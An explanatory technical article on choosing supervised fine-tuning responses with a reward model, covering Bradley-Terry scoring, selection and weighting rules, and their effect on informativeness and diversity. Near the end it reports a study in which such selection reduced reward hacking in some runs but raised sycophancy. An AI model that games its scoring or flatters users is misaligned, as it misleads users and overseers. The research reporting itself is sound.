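# Selecting Fine-Tuning Responses with a Reward Model, and Its Effect on Informativeness and Diversity

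## What it means to choose fine-tuning responses with a reward model

A large language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Post-training then teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. The first step of post-training is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on prompts paired with the responses it ought to give. People can write these responses, but that is slow and expensive, so most developers now have a model generate them. Because a model's answers to the same prompt vary a good deal in quality, developers often generate several, score each with a reward model (a second model that outputs a number for how good a response is), and fine-tune on the ones that score well. Practitioners call this rejection sampling, rejection sampling fine-tuning or reward-ranked fine-tuning,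 more or less interchangeably.

### The fine-tuning loss

SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, cross-entropy, restricted to the response. *Aryabhata* (2025), a report on a model for Indian engineering-entrance mathematics, writes it as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is a prompt, y is its response, and y_t is the response's t-th token. p_θ is the probability that a model with parameters θ assigns to that token, given the prompt and the response tokens before it. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with probability 0.1 adds about 2.3. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, which raises the probability of the training responses. The loss usually excludes prompt tokens, so the model learns to write responses rather than prompts.

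The SFT formula does not include a measure of response quality, so unless the developer adds weights, every token counts equally whether it comes from an excellent response or a mediocre one. A response left out of the dataset does not appear in the formula at all, so training does not distinguish between a response the developer rejected and one nobody considered. Training lowers the probability of omitted responses only because probabilities must sum to one, so any probability the included responses gain is lost by the others as a group. Most of a developer's influence over SFT therefore lies in the choice of data.

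### From preferences to a score

A reward model usually learns from comparisons. An annotator, human or AI, sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In *Lecture 2* of an online course on post-training, Lambert gives a typical example in which the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. The annotator prefers the response that names Rayleigh scattering, in which air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, over the one that mentions light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff".

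To get from such choices to a score, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison. If responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a judge prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives the Rayleigh answer 2.0 and the vague one 0.5. The difference of 1.5 means a predicted probability of about 0.82 that a judge prefers the Rayleigh answer. The training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, or 0.20. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70, and training would strongly raise the Rayleigh answer's score relative to the vague one's. The reward model is usually a language model with one extra layer, which converts the internal state at the response's last token into a single number.

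The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to both doesn't change it. Since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the loss doesn't determine how a 2.0 on a physics question compares with a 2.0 on a request for a poem.

The scores are also less precise than their decimal places suggest. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, trained a reward model that agreed with held-out preferences 75.48% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, found that reward-model accuracy was highest on pairs that annotators had rated far apart in quality, and lower when the two responses were closer. A reward model is therefore reasonably suited to weeding out bad answers, but less suited to choosing among good ones.

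A generative reward model writes an assessment before giving a verdict. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several works in which such models generalise better than Bradley-Terry ones, whereas Lambert reports that they tend to do worse on tests of reward models. These claims conflict less than they appear to, because Lambert is discussing general-purpose models prompted to act as judges, while the Nemotron team trains its generative reward model for the job. Where an answer is simply right or wrong, developers can use a verifier, such as a unit test or an answer key. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes using correctness checks for objective questions and reward models for subjective ones.

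### One prompt through the pipeline

For example, a developer might draw four candidate responses to the earlier sky prompt. The scores below are invented, and the values in the last column are calculated from them with the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Candidate | Score | Chance that a judge prefers the Rayleigh answer |
|---|---|---|
| Names Rayleigh scattering and explains it | 2.0 | – |
| Starts from the viewer: scattered blue light reaches the eye from every part of the sky | 1.9 | 52% |
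| Mentions light, the atmosphere "and stuff" | 0.5 | 82% |
| Claims that the sky reflects the ocean | −1.0 | 95% |

The model first generates candidate responses token by token, with a setting called temperature controlling how often it picks less likely tokens. Lambert gives 0.7 to 1.0 as the usual temperature and 10 to 30 or more as the usual number of candidates. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports sampling 10 to 30 from the latest version of the chat model. The candidates can also come from a different model. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes drawing several responses per prompt from DeepSeek-R1 and filtering them with the developers' own reward model.

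The reward model then scores each candidate separately. A selection rule uses the scores to choose the training set, and the simplest rule, best-of-n, keeps the highest-scoring candidate. The last step is ordinary SFT on the prompt and the selected response, as if an expert had written that response.

In the example, best-of-four keeps the Rayleigh answer and drops the other three. The method is meant to drop two of them. Dropping the third, the viewer's-side explanation, is odd because the reward model's scores imply that a judge would choose it 48 times in 100, yet it is excluded from the training data as completely as the ocean answer.

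Removing bad responses can matter a great deal. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) fine-tuned GLM-4.6 on 1,181 queries, with and without a rejection filter on the responses. The original model averaged 0.405 over five benchmarks. Unfiltered training lowered that to 0.205, while filtered training raised it to 0.421. Most of the difference between the two runs came from avoiding damage, since filtered training improved on the original model by only 0.016. The experiment is good evidence for removing failed responses, but it provides little evidence about ranking good ones against one another.

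Testing whether selection by the reward model helps requires a control like the one Lambert proposes in *Rejection Sampling*, a textbook chapter on the method. The control is a second model trained on responses picked at random from the same candidates. If the model trained on reward-selected responses does not beat it, either the reward model or the candidates gave no useful signal.

### Reinforcement learning and best-of-n at answer time

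Reinforcement learning (RL) puts the same scores to another use. *Select and Improve* (2026) sets the two objectives side by side. SFT maximises the log-probability of responses in a fixed dataset. RL starts from prompts alone and maximises the expected reward of whatever the model itself generates:

$$\sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\right]$$

where π is the model and R the reward. As the model changes, so do the responses that the reward model scores. Bad responses also have a different fate: the common RL algorithms push their probability down, while selection for SFT just leaves them out. *Rufus-Air* (2026) is a recent case of the RL approach. Its developers took only the prompts from an existing preference dataset, and an openly available reward model scored the responses that their model produced during training.

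*Llama 2* contrasts rejection sampling with proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the standard RL algorithm for this purpose, in terms of breadth and depth. Rejection sampling explores many responses to each prompt, all from one frozen version of the model, while PPO draws one response per prompt from a model that already includes the previous update. The difference shrinks when rejection sampling is repeated with each new model. Selection also needs less memory. According to Dong and colleagues, PPO typically needs four models in memory at once, while their method needs one at a time. Many developers combine selection with RL. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), for example, places a stage of fine-tuning on filtered responses between two stages of RL.

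Best-of-n can also run at answer time, without fine-tuning the model. The system generates n responses to a user's question, scores them and shows the user the highest-scoring one. The weights don't change, so the underlying model can still produce the same range of responses, but the system has to generate n responses for every query. Fine-tuning on the highest-scoring responses requires this extra generation only once, to build the training set, and trains the model to favor the kind of response that the reward model scores highly.

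### Where the method came from

In computational statistics, rejection sampling means drawing from an easy distribution and accepting or rejecting each draw by a rule, so that the accepted draws follow a distribution that is hard to sample directly. Keeping the response that a reward model scores highest out of ten is also called rejection sampling, but it doesn't guarantee that the kept responses follow the target distribution. Lambert traces the use of this practice in language models to WebGPT in 2021 and Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant in 2022.

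Two 2023 papers established the practice of fine-tuning a model on the responses that a reward model scores highest. RAFT (reward ranked fine-tuning), which appeared in April, samples K responses to each prompt, fine-tunes on the best one, and repeats until the reward stops rising. Starting from a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B and using 32 candidates per prompt, Dong and colleagues raised the mean reward on held-out prompts from 0.772 to 2.294, compared with 2.077 for their best PPO run. More candidates helped, but with quickly diminishing returns. Their bound on the gain from picking the best of K responses grows only with the square root of log K, so going from 8 candidates to 32 raises the bound by less than a third.

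*Llama 2* followed in July. Meta sampled responses only from its 70-billion-parameter chat model and trained the smaller models on the same selected responses. The early rounds used only rejection sampling, and Meta later added PPO on top. In a result relevant to diversity, the third version, trained only on samples from the second, became worse at writing rhyming poems even though the models were improving overall. Meta then mixed in the best samples from all earlier rounds and reported that this fixed the problem, but gave no figures.

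### Two kinds of diversity

A set of responses can be diverse in two ways. Within-prompt diversity is how much the responses to one prompt differ from each other. Across-prompt diversity is how much responses to different prompts differ and how wide a range of prompts the set covers.

A fine-tuning set can be diverse across prompts, within them, or both, and many pipelines account for only one kind of diversity. A set of 10,000 prompts on topics from tax law to knitting, each with only its highest-scoring response, varies widely across prompts but has no diversity within them. A set of the same size could instead contain ten prompts that all ask for a poem about the sea, with a thousand very different poems for each, and it would have the opposite profile. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes cutting more than ten million instruction-response pairs to fewer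 than 100,000 by combining reward scores with clustering for diversity, which it calls common practice. Clustering of this kind can preserve the range of topics without necessarily keeping more than one response to any prompt.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured both within-prompt and across-prompt diversity in trained models. They sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. For within-prompt diversity, they measured each set of 16 and averaged the results. For across-prompt diversity, they measured 500 responses together, one from each prompt. On a summarisation task, RL against a reward model cut within-prompt diversity sharply and across-prompt diversity a little. Using the same reward model to pick the best of 16 responses at answer time (best-of-16) left across-prompt diversity about level with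 plain SFT or above it on two of three measures. So the reward model alone cannot explain the across-prompt loss under RL. But Kirk and colleagues give no within-prompt figure for best-of-16, and they did not fine-tune on the responses it selected.

### How researchers measure it

The most common measure of diversity is mean embedding distance. An embedding model maps each text to a vector, placing similar texts close together, and the measure is the average distance between all pairs. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 measures on datasets in which they varied the number of categories, how evenly the data was spread across them, or how far apart they were. The researchers advise against using mean distance because several alternatives beat it on all three. Their natural-text datasets held 10,000 single sentences from Wikipedia, so it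 is unclear whether the ranking would hold for a handful of long answers.

The Vendi score, which Su and colleagues rate second overall, is easier to interpret. *The Vendi Score* (2022) describes it as the effective number of dissimilar elements in a sample. To compute it, one fills a matrix with the similarity of every pair of responses, divides each entry by the number of responses, and takes the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the eigenvalues. Ten responses score 1 if they are identical and 10 if they have nothing in common. Two identical responses and a third that is wholly different score about 1.9.

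Distinct n-grams measure only variety in wording. The measure is the number of different n-word sequences in a set of responses, usually divided by the total number of sequences. Dong and colleagues used it among other measures. For two-word sequences, their starting model scored 0.250. After RAFT with eight candidates per prompt, the score was 0.230, 0.237 or 0.263 for candidates sampled at temperature 0.7, 0.85 or 1.0, respectively. The score therefore fell or rose after selection by reward, depending on how varied the candidates were to begin with. These scores pool answers to 4,608 test prompts, so they don't measure diversity among answers to the same prompt.

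For problems with checkable answers, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A large gap between pass@k and pass@1 suggests that the model's attempts vary. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compares versions of one model after different amounts of SFT. Between moderate and excessive training, pass@1 on a mathematics test rose slightly from 15.2 to 15.8, while the gap shrank from 15.3 to 11.2. However, the gap also depends on the model's competence. The least-trained version had the most random output but a gap of only 13.7, presumably because many of its varied attempts were wrong.

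None of these quantities enters the score. A standard reward model takes one prompt and one response and returns one number, regardless of the other candidates, so it can't measure diversity, which is a property of a set. For example, two copies of the Rayleigh answer have a combined score of 4.0, while the Rayleigh answer and the viewer's-side explanation together have 3.9, so selecting by total score favors the duplicates. Does selecting by score then make the chosen answers more informative but less diverse, and under what conditions?

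## How scores are turned into a training set

Once the reward model has scored every candidate, the developer has a grid with one row per prompt and one column per candidate. Different selection rules can turn the same grid into quite different training sets. Some rules remove only bad answers, some also remove good ones, and some remove whole prompts.

### Selecting within each prompt or across the dataset

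Lambert gives a small example with five prompts and four candidates each:

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Prompt 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Prompt 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Write r_{i,j} for the score of candidate j on prompt i. Best-of-n keeps one candidate per row, the one at

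$$j_i^{*} = \arg\max_{j}\, r_{i,j}$$

and discards the other fifteen. Top K per prompt keeps the K highest scores in each row, so with K = 2 every prompt contributes its best answer and its runner-up. Top K overall ignores the rows. It puts all twenty scores in one list and keeps the K highest, wherever they come from. A fixed threshold τ keeps every response with r_{i,j} ≥ τ, so the developer doesn't know the size of the training set in advance.

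| Rule | Responses kept | Kept from prompts 1 to 5 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 20 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0.51 |
| Best per prompt | 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.76 |
| Top 2 per prompt | 10 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.67 |
| Top 5 overall | 5 | 1, 1, 2, 1, 0 | 0.78 |
| Threshold of 0.6 | 8 | 1, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 0.71 |

Global selection gets the highest mean score, but beats best-of-n by only 0.02. It keeps two responses to prompt 3 and none to prompt 5. If prompt 5 were the only question about tax law, the training set would contain nothing about tax law. On a large dataset, global selection reduces across-prompt diversity by dropping prompts where every candidate scored low, either because the generating model answers them poorly or because the reward model gives low scores to that kind of text. A threshold of 0.7 would keep the same five responses, since selecting the top K overall is equivalent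 to setting a threshold after seeing the scores.

Global selection also compares scores from different prompts, but Bradley-Terry training doesn't calibrate scores across prompts. Adding 0.2 to all four scores for prompt 5 would leave the training loss unchanged, but it would raise that prompt's best candidate from 0.6 to 0.8 and put it in the global top five. Best-of-n and top K per prompt don't have this problem, because adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change their order.

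Selecting within prompts has a different weakness, which is that best-of-n still trains the model on one of the four candidates when all of them are wrong. *RubricHub* (2026) avoids this by adding a threshold. Several models generate K candidates for each query, and each candidate's score is the total weight of the rubric criteria it satisfies, divided by the maximum. The developers drop every candidate below the threshold and keep the highest-scoring one that remains. With a threshold of 0.7 on the grid above, this rule would keep one response each for prompts 1 to 4 and none for prompt 5. Like global selection, it leaves out a prompt, but it never keeps more than one response per prompt.

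### Thresholds and verifiers

A set of responses can pass a quality threshold and still lack most of a behaviour that the model needs. In *CacheRL* (2026), a report on training models to call software tools, GPT-5 graded 1,527 expected trajectories (records of the steps a model takes on a task), and the developers kept the 673 that scored at least 3 out of 5. Adding these to the original 3,689 training examples raised the validation reward from 0.432 to 0.607, but training on the 673 alone cut the model's tool-calling rate from 83% to 52%. The kept trajectories averaged 1.5 tool calls, compared with 8.1 in the original data. The threshold is not the only possible cause, because the developers had already limited this pool to trajectories with at most five calls.

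A verifier works like a threshold, removing responses that fail without ranking those that pass, so the developer needs a second rule when a prompt has more passing responses than the training set has room for. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026), a study of recommender systems, samples eight responses to each of 6,000 prompts at temperature 1.0 and keeps the first that passes. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a report on a weather agent that runs code, keeps up to two passing responses per question, preferring those with fewer execution errors, then fewer turns, then less text.

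The second rule affects the variety of the training set. If the eight samples are independent, the first to pass is a random draw from the model's correct responses, so over many similar prompts, each type of correct answer appears in the training set about as often as the model produces it. The *Zephyrus-R1* rule instead shifts the data toward short, direct solutions. Its developers may well want this from an agent, but this preference among correct answers doesn't come from the verifier.

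### Weights instead of a cut-off

Selection gives each response a weight of one or zero. A developer can also keep every response and multiply its loss by a weight w that depends on its score:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i,j} w_{i,j}\,\log p_\theta(y_{i,j}\mid x_i)$$

In reward-weighted SFT, as Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, describe it, the weight is the reward itself when the reward is positive and zero otherwise. Another option is exponential weights, which a developer can normalise within each prompt:

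$$w_{i,j} = \frac{e^{\,r_{i,j}/\alpha}}{\sum_{k} e^{\,r_{i,k}/\alpha}}$$

The setting α is also called a temperature, though it has nothing to do with the temperature used to generate the candidates. A small α puts almost all the weight on the highest score, which amounts to best-of-n. A large α weights all the candidates about equally. For the four answers to the sky question from the previous section, the rules give these shares of the total weight:

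| Candidate | Score | Proportional to reward | Exponential, α = 1 | Exponential, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rayleigh scattering | 2.0 | 45% | 46% | 73% |
| Viewer's-side explanation | 1.9 | 43% | 42% | 27% |
| "And stuff" | 0.5 | 11% | 10% | under 0.1% |
| Ocean reflection | −1.0 | 0% | 2% | under 0.1% |

The viewer's-side explanation, which best-of-n excluded, now gets a share that reflects how close its score was to the highest. At α = 0.1, both good answers remain and the two bad ones have a share close to zero. The right α depends on the scale of the scores, so a developer has to tune it for each reward model.

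Only the differences between scores carry meaning, so adding ten to every score should not change the weights. With proportional weights, however, it would raise the ocean answer's weight from zero to 21%. Exponential weights would stay the same, because adding ten multiplies each one by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are normalized within the prompt.

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, weight responses more coarsely. The developer sets several score thresholds, and a response counts once for each threshold it passes. They tested this on scored demonstrations from a simulated robot kitchen. A policy fine-tuned on the top 5% of demonstrations scored 45.6 with equal weights and 58.2 with quality weights. The difference is only suggestive, because each result comes from three training runs, with standard deviations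 of 8.5 and 6.2.

None of these schemes gives bad responses a negative weight. Le Roux and colleagues explain that simple negative weighting fails because the log-probability of a response has no lower limit. Training can improve the objective forever by pushing a bad response's probability toward zero, which eventually wrecks the model. Dropping bad responses keeps training stable but wastes the work of generating them, especially on hard problems, where most candidates fail. The algorithm from Le Roux and colleagues keeps the negative examples but reduces their influence as the model becomes less likely to produce them.

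### Why training on filtered responses raises expected reward

SFT never sees the reward, so it isn't obvious that fine-tuning on filtered data should maximise anything to do with it. Qin and Springenberg derive the connection from older results in RL. Let π_ref be the model that generated the candidates, p_θ the model in training and R(y) a reward that is never negative. For simplicity, fix one prompt. The expected reward of the trained model can be written as an average over the reference model's responses:

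$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{p_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,R(y)\right]$$

This requires that p_θ only produce responses that π_ref could also produce. For any positive number u, u ≥ 1 + log u. Applying that to the ratio gives

$$J(\theta)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[R(y)\log p_\theta(y)\big]+C$$

where C doesn't depend on θ. If R is 1 for responses that pass the filter and 0 for the rest, the expectation on the right is the average log-probability of the passing responses, times their share of the pool. Maximising that average is ordinary SFT on the filtered data. Fine-tuning therefore raises a floor under the expected reward.

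The lower bound equals the true value only when the trained model and the reference model match, and the gap grows as they diverge. If training makes a good response ten times as likely, the true ratio is 10, but the bound replaces it with 1 + log 10, or about 3.3. Filtered SFT therefore rewards concentrating probability on a few responses less strongly than RL does.

Qin and Springenberg illustrate this with a machine that has two levers. The left lever pays out half the time and the right lever always does. A reference player picks at random and earns 0.75 on average. If only the winning pulls are kept, two thirds of them are on the right lever. A model fine-tuned on those pulls copies that proportion and earns 5/6, or about 0.83. This is an improvement, but the best strategy is to pull right every time. The filter removed the left lever's losses, which would have shown that it pays out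 less often.

Importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT) is their remedy. It multiplies each passing response's term by a ratio:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\in D^{+}}\left[\frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,\log p_\theta(y)\right]$$

D⁺ is the filtered dataset, and q is a slightly outdated copy of the model being trained. Responses that have become more likely since training began get more weight, which makes them even more likely. In the lever example, if the model fully fits the weighted data before each update of q, the odds in favour of the right lever go from 2:1 to 4:1 to 8:1 and so on, until the model pulls only that lever.

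That is the correct answer for this machine, but the same feedback can also reduce variety without increasing reward. Suppose both levers always pay and a sample of 100 wins happens to contain 51 from the right and 49 from the left. Plain SFT would learn a 51:49 split. Unrestricted importance weighting would amplify this chance difference with each update, and after fifty updates the model would choose the right lever about 88% of the time. Qin and Springenberg warn of collapse and limit the ratios, to between 0.2 and 1.8 in their language-model experiments.

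A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned with iw-SFT on 1,000 worked solutions scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 56.7% for plain SFT on the same data. This is a difference of three problems out of 30. On the larger MATH500 test, iw-SFT scored 94.8% and plain SFT scored 94.4%. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) later included iw-SFT as a baseline and found that it performed worse than that paper's own method.

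Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found the same feedback in dynamic fine-tuning, which weights each response by the probability the model already gives it. They show that the weights concentrate on a shrinking part of the training data. With 10,000 examples, the method averaged 27.8 on mathematics tests, against 16.7 for plain SFT. On medical questions it averaged 29.2, below both plain SFT at 33.4 and the model before fine-tuning at 31.4. Adding a penalty for drifting from the starting model raised the medical average to 42.0 and the mathematics average slightly, to 28.8. Sharper weighting can therefore help, but it seems to need something that keeps the model near its starting distribution.

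### A common frame for the rules

Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, put most of these rules into one framework, generalised rejection sampling fine-tuning, or GRAFT. A selection rule becomes an acceptance function, which gives the probability of keeping a candidate. That probability may depend on the candidate's score, on its rank in the pool, and on what else the pool contains. If a(y) is the average chance that the rule accepts response y, the accepted responses follow the distribution

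$$p(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,a(y)$$

Anil and colleagues prove that this distribution is also the solution to an RL problem. It maximises a reshaped reward, α log a(y), minus α times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Each selection rule therefore implicitly penalises moving away from the reference model, and the rules differ in how they reshape the reward. Their experiments use diffusion models, which generate images and molecules, but the proof covers any model that produces independent samples. The result describes the training data, which the fine-tuned model learns only approximately.

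Classical rejection sampling accepts a response with probability exp((r − r_max)/α), where r_max is the highest possible reward. The accepted responses follow a distribution proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r/α), so this is the sampling version of exponential weights. When α is small, it rejects nearly every response, so developers usually prefer rules that keep a fixed share of the candidates.

A verifier that keeps every passing response has a(y) = 1 for correct responses and 0 for the others, so the reshaped reward is the same for all correct responses. If the original model solved a problem by algebra three times as often as by geometry, the filtered data has the same three-to-one ratio, and the only variety lost is among the incorrect responses.

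For top K of M candidates, the acceptance probability depends on F, the share of the model's responses that score below the one in question. Averaged over the possible pools, it is

$$a=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\binom{M-1}{k}F^{\,M-1-k}(1-F)^{k}$$

For best-of-M this reduces to F to the power M − 1. Multiplying a by M/K gives the number of times as common a response becomes in the training set as it was among the raw candidates:

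| Position in the model's score distribution | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Top 4 of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile | 0.50 | 0.0005 | 0.07 |
| 75th percentile | 1.69 | 0.21 | 1.85 |
| 90th percentile | 2.92 | 3.29 | 3.78 |
| 99th percentile | 3.88 | 13.8 | 4.00 |

Best-of-16 selection makes responses at the 75th percentile about a fifth as common as before, even though they are better than most of what the model writes. Keeping the top four of the same sixteen makes them nearly twice as common. Best-of-n selection depends only on rank, so it discards a response that trails the best by 0.1 just as it discards one that trails by 10. This is a drawback when the reward model is unreliable on close calls.

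The framework also allows rules that depend on the rest of the pool. Anil and colleagues accept only one copy from each group of duplicates to reduce repetition in their molecule generator's output, so a copy of a rare valid molecule is more likely to be accepted than a copy of a common one.

### The bias toward easy prompts

Most pipelines generate the same number of candidates for every prompt. If a verifier then keeps every response that passes, the training set skews toward prompts the model can already handle. With eight samples per prompt, an easy prompt with a 90% pass rate contributes 7.2 responses on average. A hard prompt with a 10% pass rate contributes 0.8 on average and has a 43% chance of contributing none. Best-of-n with a reward model avoids this imbalance by taking one response per prompt, whether or not it is correct.

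The usual way to stop prompts with many high-scoring responses from dominating the training set is to cap the number of responses kept per prompt. *Zephyrus-R1* gives this reason for its limit of two. The limit was needed because 31.7% of attempts by its 4-billion-parameter model, and 55.0% by its 27-billion-parameter model, earned full credit and recorded the required tool call. *ActICL* (2026), on agents that learn from examples in their input, also keeps at most two full-score responses per query. It fills a quota of 4,000 for each model, chosen to cover different data sources and patterns of action. *EmbodiedMind* (2026), on models for robots, keeps prompts that the model solves only some of the time, adds a limited share of those it always solves, and drops those it never solves.

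A cap restrains the easy prompts but cannot produce a correct answer to a hard one. For that, the developer has to spend more samples on it. Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, calculate how many. Their method, GVM, starts from the gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters. They average the gradient over the accepted responses to each prompt, so that a prompt with seven correct answers doesn't outweigh a prompt with one. The average from a single answer is noisy, though. For a prompt with pass rate p_i and n_i samples, the noise is at most

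$$\frac{G_i^2}{p_i\,n_i}$$

where G_i reflects the typical size of the gradient from a correct response to that prompt. Minimising the total noise for a fixed number of samples gives

$$n_i \;\propto\; \frac{G_i}{\sqrt{p_i}}$$

If the two prompts above have equal G, the hard one should get three times as many samples as the easy one. Splitting the same sixteen samples 12 to 4 gives an average of 1.2 correct responses to the hard prompt and 3.6 to the easy one, so the imbalance falls from 9:1 to 3:1. The chance of getting no correct responses to the hard prompt falls from 43% to 28%. The full formula adds a term that reduces the number of samples for prompts with a pass rate near zero, which may be too hard for the model or have a wrong answer key.

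The method must generate a batch of responses to every prompt before it can estimate p_i and G_i. Yao and colleagues tested it on two Qwen mathematics models, with repeated rounds of generation and training. Compared with equal sampling, it raised the average accuracy over five benchmarks from 36.4 to 39.6 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but only from 49.06 to 49.13 for the 7-billion one. They report that the smaller model needed between a quarter and a half as many training steps. These accuracy and speed results make it plausible that the trained model handles a wider range of problems, but they don't measure the variety of its solutions.

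### Selected data against a random subset

A smaller, filtered dataset can do well simply because fewer examples were enough. Atla, a company that builds models for grading other models' responses, controlled for this in *Atla Selene Mini* (2025). The training mix contained 577,000 examples from 16 public datasets. Atla suspected that four of the largest datasets were uneven in quality, so it scored their examples with ArmoRM, an existing reward model, and removed those below a threshold set separately for each dataset. To test the filter, it compared training on a filtered subset with training on a random subset of the same size, for example 20,000 examples each, and measured accuracy on held-out pairwise preferences and correlation with held-out scores.

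Filtering helped a great deal on some datasets and much less on others, and Atla used the results to decide which datasets to filter. This is decent evidence that a reward model can find better training data, and that a developer shouldn't assume it will. The evidence is limited for selecting fine-tuning responses, because Atla filtered existing examples rather than choosing among several candidates for one prompt, and its training loss combined SFT with a preference objective. The experiment also measured how well the resulting judge performed, but not diversity.

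Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2027) test the selection rule more closely in *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs*. They had GPT-5.4 write five candidate lines of reasoning for each customer history in a video-game dataset, then scored each candidate by how much it raised a model's probability of predicting the customer's next purchase. To train three models, they kept one of the five at random, the first with a positive score, or the one with the highest score. After fine-tuning and an identical round of RL, the models scored 0.0587, 0.0594 and 0.0746, respectively, on a measure of how high they ranked the right product.

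The pass/fail rule barely beat chance because 94% of candidates passed it. Ranking worked better because the best and worst candidates for a customer often differed considerably. But the score was unusually well matched to the task because it used the correct answer. A general reward model doesn't see the correct answer, so a gain this large probably doesn't carry over to open-ended questions.

Testing whether the selected responses beat a random subset on the target task also doesn't show what else they teach the model. This matters for safety training, which often uses responses written by models. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes OpenAI's deliberative alignment as relying on strong reasoning models that write safer responses when their instructions include a safety policy. Developers fine-tune on such responses and often follow with RL against a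 reward model.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested fine-tuning models with known faults on best-of-n responses chosen by an openly available reward model. Reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, decreased in 13 of 20 runs. If increases and decreases were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, systematically increased. The reward model had evidently scored some sycophantic responses highly enough for them to be selected.

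## What informative and relevant mean for a training response

Developers select responses by reward, hoping that the high-scoring ones are also informative. "Informative" can mean two things. Content informativeness is how much useful, relevant information a response gives its reader. Training informativeness is how much the model being trained would learn from it. A response can be high in one and very low in the other.

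Suppose a model already explains why the sky is blue with a full account of Rayleigh scattering, and gives each token a probability of about 0.98. A reader can learn a lot from this response, but fine-tuning on it barely changes the model. The gradient of the SFT loss with respect to the model's raw score for each token has size 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. That is about 0.02 for these tokens, compared with 0.9 for a token with a probability of 0.1.

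Suppose a user asks the same model what their sister said at breakfast, and the model invents a conversation. A training response of "I don't know" gives the reader almost no information. But the model assigns it a low probability, and training on it could change how the model handles other questions it has no way of answering.

A measure of training informativeness has to separate responses that are unexpected but useful from noise. High loss alone can't do this, because a string of random letters would have a very high loss and teach the model nothing useful.

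### What goes into a single reward score

Annotation guidelines may list depth, completeness and relevance to the prompt as criteria, but Bradley-Terry training uses only the annotator's choice, not the reason for it. In a simplified example, a reward model adds up scores for the three criteria. One response earns 1.2 for depth, 0.3 for completeness and 0.5 for relevance. Another earns 0.3 for depth, 1.2 for completeness and 0.5 for relevance. Both total 2.0, so a developer can't tell from the total which response is deeper and which is more complete.

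A real reward model may not contain three such terms. Any feature that tends to accompany preferred responses, such as length, can raise the score. A rubric score like the one in *RubricHub* is easier to interpret because the grader records which criteria each response satisfied.

Researchers can also score content directly. *Plan-and-Refine* (Salemi, Samarinas and Zamani, 2025) uses ICAT, which measures both a response's factual accuracy and how many relevant aspects of the question it covers. The paper cites earlier work in which GPT-4 covered fewer than half of the relevant subtopics on average. It also reports that giving a model retrieved documents made its answers more factual but reduced their coverage. A single score combining accuracy and coverage could therefore rise, fall or stay level when documents are added.

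Salemi and colleagues' system samples several plans for an answer, each listing aspects to cover, then writes and refines a response to each plan. A reward model trained for coverage and factuality picks the final response. To train the planner, they drew 32 plans for each question and fine-tuned it on the one or two whose responses scored in the top 5%. The full system beat the best baseline by 13.1% and 15.4% on two sets of questions. In a small user study, annotators preferred its responses to those of the best retrieval baseline 63% of the time. This suggests that preference labels reflect coverage and accuracy, but fairly weakly.

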